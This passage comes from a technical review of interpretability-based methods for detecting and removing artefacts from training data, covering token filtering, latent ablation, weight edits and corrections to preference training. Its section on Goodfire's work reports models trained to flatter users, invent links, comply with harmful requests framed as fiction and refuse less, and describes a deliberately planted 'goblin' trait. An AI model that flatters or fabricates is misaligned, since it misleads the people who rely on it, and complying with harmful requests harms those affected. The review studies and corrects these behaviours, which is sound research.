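Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. To reach layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, a token passes through about 6.3 billion parameters, and the SAE adds about 1%. Processing a trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The classifier's two models have about 270 million parameters in total, excluding their vocabulary tables, so they would take about 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations. On H100 GPUs running at 400 trillion operations per second, the SAE method would take about 8,800 GPU hours and the classifier about 375.

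Whether 8,800 GPU hours is too much depends on the size of the model trained on the text, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the largest that Rathi and Radford trained, labelling the data with Gemma and the SAE would take more compute than the training itself, while the classifier would add about 5% to the training compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, labelling with Gemma and the SAE would add only 3%.

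However, developers screen far more text than they keep. Reflection AI kept less than a tenth of its 111 trillion tokens of English web text. At that rate, screening the entire pool with Gemma and the SAE would take about a third as much compute as training the 70-billion-parameter model on what remained. The classifier would take between 1% and 2% as much compute as that training. A developer could reduce either amount by first running rules that need little compute.

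A distilled classifier may also be more accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes that use SAE latents tend to do worse than ordinary probes when labelled examples are available. Rathi and Radford therefore used the SAE only to create the labels.

### Filtering tokens or documents

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They filtered medical tokens either by masking, which left the tokens in the context, or by removal, which replaced each token with a placeholder and masked the placeholder. For comparison, they trained other models after dropping medical documents.

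Their document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.941) than the token classifier, but it was a worse filter. It classified 18% of documents as medical, yet according to the SAE labels only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents contained a little medical text. Only about 23% had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. A document filter therefore has to discard non-medical text, let medical text through, or do both.

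To compare token filtering and document filtering fairly, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models at filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods made the models equally bad at predicting medical papers, token filtering harmed their predictions of biology papers less.

Token filtering also had a much larger effect than document filtering on the biggest models. With token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

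The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less certain than it looks, because it appears to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models to sizes below those in the series. Compute in this series grows with roughly the square of model size, so the smallest model used about 1/890 of the compute of the largest. But other tests make the direction of the result clear. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token removal made correct answers to common health questions at least ten times rarer. Scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a small drop in biology.

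The filtered models also relearned medicine slowly. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to do this as a model treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Models trained with masking needed three times as many, and models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

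Filtering is most effective when it begins at the start of training. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through, its effect on compute was about ten times smaller. If artefacts behave like medical knowledge, developers who discover one late in a training run would gain less from masking it then.

### Errors in the labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with 11% of the SAE's labels. To find out how much these errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained more models. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

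A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch nearly all the unwanted tokens, but this also catches many good ones. In Rathi and Radford's models, which had up to 521 million parameters, this approach worked better with scale, because larger models could learn enough from the good text that remained. But removing more tokens also made the models worse at everything else.

To get coarse training labels, Rathi and Radford asked Claude Sonnet 4 to label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse as filters than those trained on SAE labels. Token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could also improve on labels from a much weaker classifier.

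This weakens the case for using an SAE. If a language model can recognise the unwanted text on a page, a developer can train a good token classifier without one. An SAE would be most useful for finding artefacts that nobody has described, or for marking exactly where an artefact occurs in a sentence.

### Which steps carry over to artefacts

Most of the procedure could work unchanged. A developer could select latents for garbled text or page menus, label a sample of the corpus, train a small classifier and mask the tokens it flags. Extending labels to neighbouring tokens should help with broken characters, which often span several tokens. Rathi and Radford also transferred their labels from Gemma's tokeniser to their own by flagging any new token that overlapped a flagged one, and the same rule would work for damaged bytes.

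Selecting the latents may be harder. A few wrong descriptions make little difference among 600 medical latents, but an artefact might have only one or two latents. The rule requiring two active latents could then miss the artefact, and a single wrong description could ruin the labels. The developer would need to test each latent on deliberately damaged text instead of relying on its description.

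Rarity is another untested problem. Medical text is common in FineWeb-Edu, but an artefact may affect only one token in 10,000. A larger share of the flags would then be false alarms. The classifier's errors would also be systematic. For example, a classifier that mistakes accented letters for encoding errors might mask much of the French text, which could do more harm than the same number of random errors.

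Rathi and Radford trained their classifier's small language models on educational pages and medical papers, where badly damaged text is presumably uncommon. A classifier for artefacts should probably use models trained on raw web pages instead. The evidence for matching the training text to the task is weak, however, because adding more medical papers barely changed the test score. Developers would also still need deduplication, since a classifier that reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time cannot detect that a notice is repeated across a million pages.

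Rathi and Radford also measured success differently, by how bad their models became at predicting medical text. Being bad at predicting page menus has no value in itself. Removing an artefact is worthwhile if the model then predicts clean text better, stops reproducing the artefact, or learns as much from fewer tokens. Their results don't show that filtering artefacts would have any of these effects.

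### Selecting data by its features

A developer can also use SAE features to choose which examples to keep, for example by matching the data to a target dataset. In *Matched Data, Better Models*, Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature occurred in a target dataset, then selected image-caption pairs for pretraining whose features occurred in similar proportions. On a standard benchmark for filtering image-text data, their method came within 1% of the best published results and used less than a fifth of the leading method's GPU hours.

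Matching could remove artefacts without anyone identifying them. If a menu feature were almost never active in the target, the selected data would contain few menus. But matching would also remove any legitimate format that the target lacked.

The other approach is to choose data that covers as many features as possible. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to choose varied examples from post-training text. Models trained on these examples outperformed those trained on data chosen by other methods.

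Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, used a similar approach on image-text post-training data. They grouped similar examples, then used SAE features to select varied ones within each group. Models trained on 10% of one dataset selected this way reached 102.1% of the average score from training on all of it, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%. Selection by SAE features without the grouping reached 101.4%, so the features accounted for most of the gain over random selection.

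Coverage methods could easily make artefacts more common. Sun and colleagues use a scoring rule in which the credit for a feature is proportional to 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of selected examples that already have it. If 99 selected examples already contain dialogue, another gets 1/100 of the full credit for that feature, while the first example with mojibake gets full credit for its unusual feature. Sun and colleagues add a quality score so that the method does not choose poor examples just because they are different. Anyone using coverage to select web text would need a similar safeguard.

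*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai et al., 2026) used SAE features to select and order mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Using about 43% of the problems, the method raised a small model's average accuracy from 49.5% to 52.6%. Running the SAE on all 103,022 problems took about one GPU hour, but a large pretraining corpus contains tens or hundreds of thousands of times as much text.

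Unlike these four studies, *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) selected pretraining text for a language model, but it did not use an SAE. It measured diversity by how differently each document would change a small model's weights, then trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Selecting for diversity alone raised average benchmark scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points over random selection. Combining diversity with a quality score raised them by about 1.5 points. An SAE-based method for selecting pretraining text would have to beat this result, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

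### What ordinary quality classifiers remove

Most developers select web text by training a quality classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from the rest of the corpus, then keeping the highest-scoring share. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) used pretraining data to test the common assumption that this works by finding documents that resemble the good set, and found that it was mostly wrong.

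An ideal classifier ranks documents by

*p*(document in the good set) ÷ *p*(document in the corpus).

Suppose encyclopaedia articles make up 10% of the good set and 5% of the corpus, while worked science problems make up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the corpus. The ratio is 2 for the articles and 20 for the problems, so the classifier scores the problems higher even though the articles are more typical of the good set. It gives higher scores to documents that are unlike most of the corpus.

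Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of a corpus. Accuracy on science questions generally rose, but for most choices of good set, the models eventually became worse at predicting the good set itself. In another experiment, the researchers created a good set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. When they used that set to train a classifier and then trained a model on the 1% of the corpus that the classifier ranked highest, accuracy rose to 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

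They then tested whether the classifier's scores measure cleanliness by checking whether training on cleaner data improves a model's predictions even on dirtier data. When they dirtied the data by shuffling the tokens in some documents, models trained on mixtures with fewer shuffled documents usually did better on mixtures with more of them. This pattern disappeared when they ranked documents by classifier score. The scores seem to depend more on a document's style or subject than on how damaged it is.

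A quality classifier may therefore reject a clean page of sports results and accept a science lesson with a navigation menu in the middle. An artefact classifier could remove the menu from the lesson and leave the sports page unchanged. The study does not show how much removing such text would improve a model, since its gains come from choosing different documents.

### The cost of filtering too much

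Standard filters for English corpora discard most of the web. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five of them to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the rules above and others) | 13% |
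| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each of its five filtered versions, making many passes over the data. With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached lower prediction error on three cleaner text collections when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

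This experiment is not yet a reason to stop filtering. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models soon had little new to learn from them. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform RefinedWeb only when training used about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times as many as the largest pretraining run they cite. Small samples also contain few duplicates, so the experiment provides little evidence about notices that occur on millions of pages.

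They also deliberately added junk documents to the pretraining data. Documents made of random strings hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Documents with shuffled words helped a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, probably because words on the same subject still appeared together.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to the training data of a model the size of the original GPT-2. The tokens were meant to imitate the output of decoding errors. Prediction error on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise. Average accuracy on four classification tasks hardly changed.

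When the noise came from a narrow range of tokens, the model learned to predict it more easily and had lower error on clean text than with the same amount of uniform noise. But average accuracy on the four tasks fell by 1.4 percentage points when the researchers used a linear classifier on the model's activations, though not when they used a small neural network. Real artefacts also tend to repeat the same few tokens, so uniform noise may be too mild a test. In both studies, most of the junk was also separate from the good text, which makes it easier for a model to treat the two differently. Junk inside good text, such as a menu in the middle of an article, could do more damage.

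A moderate amount of random junk does little harm, so a filter that also removes much good text can easily make a model worse. Filters are most likely to wrongly remove text in unusual formats. A page of code, a price list or a table may lack the two common English words that a filter requires, and a table of zeros can break a rule against repetition. The standard web filters would have removed most of Reflection AI's technical pages, and Kocur's rule for alphabetic words removed half the digits in a Polish corpus.

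Filtering may also remove dialect writing, because a language classifier may give it a low score and a latent for typos may respond to its spelling. None of these studies measured this effect. A developer could test for it by running the filter on dialect writing and on standard prose about the same subjects, then comparing how much it removes from each.

Filtering could also make a model worse at handling messy input, such as a badly scanned letter. Nait Saada and colleagues' tests on shuffled documents give some evidence of this. Training on less shuffled data usually prepared a model better for more shuffled data, but training on unshuffled data was an exception, so some exposure to the damage seems to have been necessary.

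Masking might avoid this problem because the damaged text stays in the context. Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens in their filtered models almost as well as in the unfiltered one. But the models trained with token filtering were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained with masked artefacts might detect that a page is damaged but be unable to reconstruct its original text.

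### The missing retraining experiment

No published study appears to have used a feature to find an artefact, removed that artefact from a pretraining corpus and trained a new model from scratch. Such a study would provide the most direct evidence for this approach. Rathi and Radford trained models from scratch after removing a subject from the data, rather than an artefact. The OLMo 2 developers did remove an artefact, but they found it without an SAE.

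The OLMo 2 case shows how retraining can help measure how much of a problem a suspected artefact explains. The developers noticed sudden spikes in the gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the model's weights. They read the batches where the spikes occurred and found long repeated strings, which were a likely cause. However, the same string could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop causing spikes after the developers shuffled the data. They compared a run that masked the repetitions with one that did not, and found that masking removed many of the spikes but not all.

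An experiment with SAE features would need at least four versions of a corpus: one unfiltered, one with the artefact masked by a classifier trained on SAE labels, one with it masked by the best simple rule, and one with the same number of tokens masked at random. The random version would separate the effect of removing the artefact from that of training on less text. The researchers would train a model on each version, then compare the models' prediction error on clean pages, how often they reproduce the artefact, and how well they handle damaged input.

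Such an experiment would need fairly little compute. Training a model with 521 million parameters efficiently takes about 10 billion tokens, or about a day on one H100 GPU. Training the four versions with five random seeds each would take about 20 GPU days. The repeats are necessary because the effect could be as small as the 0.2% increase in prediction error that Ru and colleagues measured with 5% noise.

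## Limiting what a model learns from artefacts

Cleaning a corpus only helps models that have not yet been trained on it. A developer with a finished model can instead ablate the unwanted features, edit the weights, or correct what the model learns in later training. Researchers have tried all three methods, but on biased labels, emoticons and chat behaviour rather than on artefacts in pretraining data.

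### Ablating irrelevant latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unintended cue from a classifier. They designed it for cases where the cue predicts the label perfectly in the training data, so no example shows that the cue is irrelevant. An artefact could cause this problem if, say, every document in one class came from the same website and kept its page footer. SHIFT has four steps:

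1. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's correct answers.
2. Read the latents that contribute most, and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still at zero.

Measuring each latent's contribution exactly would take a separate run for every latent, so the first step uses an approximation:

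effect of removing a latent ≈ −(its value) × (gradient of the score with respect to it).

If a latent has a value of 3, and raising it by 1 would raise the log-probability of the correct label by 0.2, then setting it to zero should lower that log-probability by about 0.6. To make this estimate more accurate, the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

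They tested SHIFT on labelled biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The first step selected 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, and the researchers judged 55 and 43 of these irrelevant. One of the latents judged irrelevant promoted words associated with women.

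| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

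The gender columns show the share of answers that matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender had no overall influence. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often. With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on the biased set did not bring the bias back, because the gender latents stayed at zero.

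Ablating the same number of random latents had almost no effect. The researchers also tried SHIFT on neurons, but could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to ablate, Pythia's accuracy on the worst group reached only 41.5%, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded information about the profession.

### How much came from gendered words

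Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and found that much of the improvement came from individual words. Ten of the 55 ablated latents belonged to the SAE for the embedding layer, where the model represents each token without its context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

The same researchers also removed the bias without an SAE. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary probe on layer 1 of the model. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A probe on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, reached only 86.5%.

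The critics concluded that the biographies task was too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful, not that the method fails. The same doubt applies to many artefacts, because a developer can delete HTML tags or mojibake with a text search, just as the critics deleted pronouns. SHIFT would be more valuable against cues with no fixed wording, such as the layout of a page menu, but the biographies task does not test it on such cues.

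SHIFT also depends on the SAE. Marks and colleagues point out that anything the SAE doesn't capture remains uninterpreted, and that different people may judge the same latent differently.

### Editing one piece of a weight matrix

SHIFT suppresses latents each time the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues instead changed the weights, using VPD, their parameter decomposition method. In the earlier example, a subcomponent read the first number of an activation and wrote it in the direction **u** = (0, 2). Changing **u** to (2, 0) would change its output for the activation (3, 1) from (0, 6) to (6, 0). For an activation such as (0, 5), it would still read 0 and write nothing, so the edit would have no direct effect.

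The researchers wanted their model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o". Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so the researchers could not simply make "o" more likely after every colon. They found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of an emoticon but barely active on the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its **u** with the direction that raises the score of "o".

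The edit worked, but conventional training did better when given enough examples. The researchers trained LoRAs, which are small additions to the same weight matrix, to produce the same behaviour. They measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general. Compared with the manual edit, a LoRA trained on ten examples had smaller side effects near emoticons but larger ones on general text. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the edit on both measures.

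However, the researchers had used the subcomponent to find those 947 examples. Rathi and Radford similarly used SAE latents to label data, then trained a separate classifier. In both cases, the interpretability method provided good labels, and ordinary training made better use of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they cherry-picked emoticons because few subcomponents handled them. The model also had only 67 million parameters. It had learned emoticons in pretraining, but they are not artefacts, because people type them on purpose. To apply the method to an artefact such as page menus, a developer could set **u** to zero in a subcomponent that responds to them. If several subcomponents respond to menus, as six did to emoticons, the developer might have to edit them all.

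### Predicting what a model will learn

Preventing a model from learning a behaviour may be easier than removing it later. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this with post-training preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. Each example in such data has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model can pick up any systematic difference between them. If the preferred responses happen to contain more bold text, for example, the model may learn to use bold text everywhere.

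Most of the experiments used Dolci, a dataset used to train the open Olmo 3 models. The researchers removed pairs with an empty response, which left 259,842 pairs. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and trained an SAE with about 65,000 latents on the resulting model. The paper is inconsistent about the SAE's layer (20 or 24) and about whether its training text combined chats with web pages or with the Pile. Either mixture contains some pretraining text, so the SAE may have latents for some web artefacts.

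The researchers work at Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product called Silico and therefore has an interest in the results. Goodfire calls the method predictive data debugging. Its main version works as follows:

1. Group latents that tend to be active in the same texts. This produced 814 groups.
2. Cluster the preference pairs by the groups active in either response, which produced 512 clusters. This step ignores which response was preferred, so the clusters do not already contain the answer.
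3. For each pair and each group of *n* latents, calculate

   *u* = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*_g − *r*_g),

   where *c*_g is 1 if latent *g* is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response and 0 otherwise, and *r*_g is the same for the rejected response.
4. Subtract the average *u* outside a cluster from the average inside it.

Suppose a group has ten latents related to web links. If five pass the 1% threshold in the preferred response and two in the rejected one, *u* is 0.3. If *u* averages 0.3 in a cluster about health and 0.1 elsewhere, the score is 0.2, so the preference for links is stronger in answers about health. Subtracting the average elsewhere is necessary because preferred responses might, for example, be longer and activate more latents of every kind.

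The 814 groups and 512 clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, some of which will have high scores by chance. The researchers keep only those whose score has the same sign in both halves of the data. This test is weak because a random score passes it half the time, but they then rank the combinations by the smaller of the two scores, which gives more protection.

A second version first groups latents that are active on similar prompts, then looks for response features that the data favours or disfavours when a prompt strongly activates one of those groups. This can distinguish a dataset that favours refusing dangerous requests from one that favours refusing harmless requests for advice.

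### Predicted and actual changes

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO, gave the same prompts to the model before and after training, and measured how much each group of latents changed in the responses. The main version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.9). The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58. Its prompt groups often covered only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

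The 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable because the prompts came from Dolci and the same SAE produced the predictions and measured the outcome. The result shows that DPO changed the measured features as the data suggested it would on familiar kinds of prompt. The test did not measure how accurately the method predicts behaviour that people would notice, or behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

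The researchers also read the highest-scoring combinations and found several unwanted patterns. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, while the rejected response refused. Other pairs favoured flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions, or adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. One cluster, which people would be unlikely to think of testing for, consisted of fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

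Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account, argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what training will change, whereas features come from the model itself. That may be an advantage, but when Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods, hypotheses from an SAE covered about as many of the differences between two datasets as hypotheses from a language model. Access to the data matters with either method. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci and Olmo, points out that the Goodfire team could trace behaviours to individual pairs because the data, intermediate models and training recipes were all public.

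### Four ways to change what the model learns

The researchers' corrections are based on a standard result about training with a reward. If *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal trained model satisfies

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where π₀ is the model before training. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward gives one of them an extra 1.4 because it contains links. With β = 1, training raises its probability from 50% to about 80%. Subtracting 1.4 from its reward would keep it at 50%. The researchers compared four ways to achieve this:

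- Data filtering removes the examples or tokens that contain the unwanted property.
- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the property's score from the reward. The score can come from an SAE latent or a probe.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the property during training. The model can then attribute the property to the instruction, which developers leave out when the model is in use.
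- Activation steering adds the property's direction to the activations during training. Responses with the property already look likely, so training has less reason to make them more so.

### Planted goblins

The researchers tested these methods on a fault they had planted themselves. They rewrote the responses to about 5% of Dolci's SFT prompts to include the word "goblin" in the explanations. For about 5% of the preference prompts, they generated new pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned goblins. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of standard benchmark tasks unrelated to goblins. All four methods greatly reduced this rate.

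Token filtering worked less well for cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict than for goblins, because these traits have no particular words to remove. For the same reason, it should work better on mojibake or a stray tag than on a page with badly ordered text.

The goblin test comes closer to planting an artefact than anything else in this work. But it mainly tests removal, because the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples they had written to contain the trait. Goodfire reports that its pipeline also identified the goblins in the data, though a word count would have found them too.

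### Formatting and refusals

Excessive formatting is a more realistic test. Training on Dolci made the model use more bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal lines and tables. The researchers tried to suppress one of these at a time and counted all five with a text search. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, often returning formatting to its pre-DPO level with little loss of benchmark accuracy.

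Suppressing one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A probe trained to detect bold text, for example, may respond to formatting in general. SAE latents had fewer side effects but removed less of the target formatting, probably because the SAE had split each kind among several latents. Someone trying to suppress leftover HTML tags could face the same choice between a broad detector that also reduces legitimate code and a narrow one that misses some tags.

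The researchers also tried to restore refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO had made these models less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting did not help reliably.

After activation steering on the preferred responses during training, the refusal direction had less effect on the trained model, apparently because training had changed the model in a way that counteracted the steering. Steering on the rejected responses worked better.

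### Invented links and flattery

The methods were less successful with behaviours tied to particular prompts. After DPO, the model added many more links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links the researchers checked were invented. The best intervention significantly reduced the number of links, but not to its level before DPO. Goodfire expects a full solution to require other methods, such as rewriting the data.

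The reduction in flattery about physics was not statistically significant. The problem was also hard to detect with general tests, because DPO hardly changed the model's overall tendency to flatter. The model already flattered users a great deal before DPO, and reward shaping brought flattery back to roughly that level but no lower. Stronger settings made the model less accurate.

Bhalla and colleagues used probe-based data attribution to look for other flattering examples. This method uses a probe to find the training examples behind a behaviour. They found few clear cases outside the physics cluster. They argue that the data contained too little of the general behaviour for a correction at this stage to affect it.

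A behaviour can survive the removal of its apparent cause, as happened with the fan fiction. The researchers used a text search to delete matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the earlier SFT data. Other preference pairs may also have encouraged fan fiction in general, including this kind.

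### Unexpected language switching in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. For example, the model replied in Russian to an unhappy user who was awake at 3 a.m. drinking vodka. Researchers traced the behaviour to badly processed data.

Researchers examined this prompt with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. On the word "next", well before the mention of vodka, the oracle described the text as opening with Russian. An SAE feature for Russia was also active on that word. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the oracle mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it. These results showed that the model had inferred a native language for the user,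 but not where it had learned to do so.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that a related tool, which also describes activations in words, helped researchers find the training data responsible. Its descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* identifies them as SFT examples, so they were post-training data.

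The mismatch is an artefact, and training encouraged the model to learn it because subtle signs of translation in an English prompt help to predict a Russian response. A filter that checked the prompts and responses separately would have missed it, since each was good text in its own language. A program that compared their languages would have caught it, but someone would have had to suspect the mismatch before writing that program.

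The interpretability tools helped by giving the researchers a specific idea to check in the data. The descriptions in words led to the discovery, and the SAE feature supported the idea.

### Compared with cleaning the data

| Fix | How to undo it | Side effects | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating latents | Stop ablating them | Weaker Gemma classifier until retraining | Cues that the SAE does not capture |
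| Editing weights | Restore the old weights | Changed predictions on unrelated text | Other subcomponents with the same role |
| Correcting DPO | Repeat DPO from the earlier model | Less formatting of other kinds | Behaviour from earlier training |
| Cleaning the corpus | Retrain from scratch | Loss of good text | Artefacts that the detector missed |

Fixes to a trained model are much easier to undo than changes to its pretraining corpus. Even repeating DPO takes little compute compared with repeating pretraining. Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs would contain about 260 million tokens if each pair had 1,000, whereas a pretraining corpus can contain trillions. A developer could therefore try several corrections after pretraining with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to test one change to the corpus.

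Cleaning can be more selective than ablation because it acts on individual passages. A developer can remove base64 code from a news article and keep it in a lesson on base64. Ablating a base64 latent affects how the model handles both texts, so the model might lose the ability to decode base64 when a user wants it to. Ablating a subcomponent that responds to base64 only where it is an artefact would avoid this, as with the emoticons, but such a subcomponent may not exist.

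Fixes after training are also more likely to leave some of the artefact's influence in the model. In SHIFT, the low match between the classifier's predictions and gender shows that the classifier no longer relied on gender, but the model's other activations may still have encoded it. A model that no longer writes page menus may still represent them and produce them again after further training.

In Rathi and Radford's relearning test, medical knowledge returned much faster after removal from a trained model than after token filtering, which suggests that this difference can be large. The same test would work for artefacts. A developer could take a repaired model and a model trained on a cleaned corpus, fine-tune both on a few pages that contain the artefact, and measure how quickly each begins to reproduce it.
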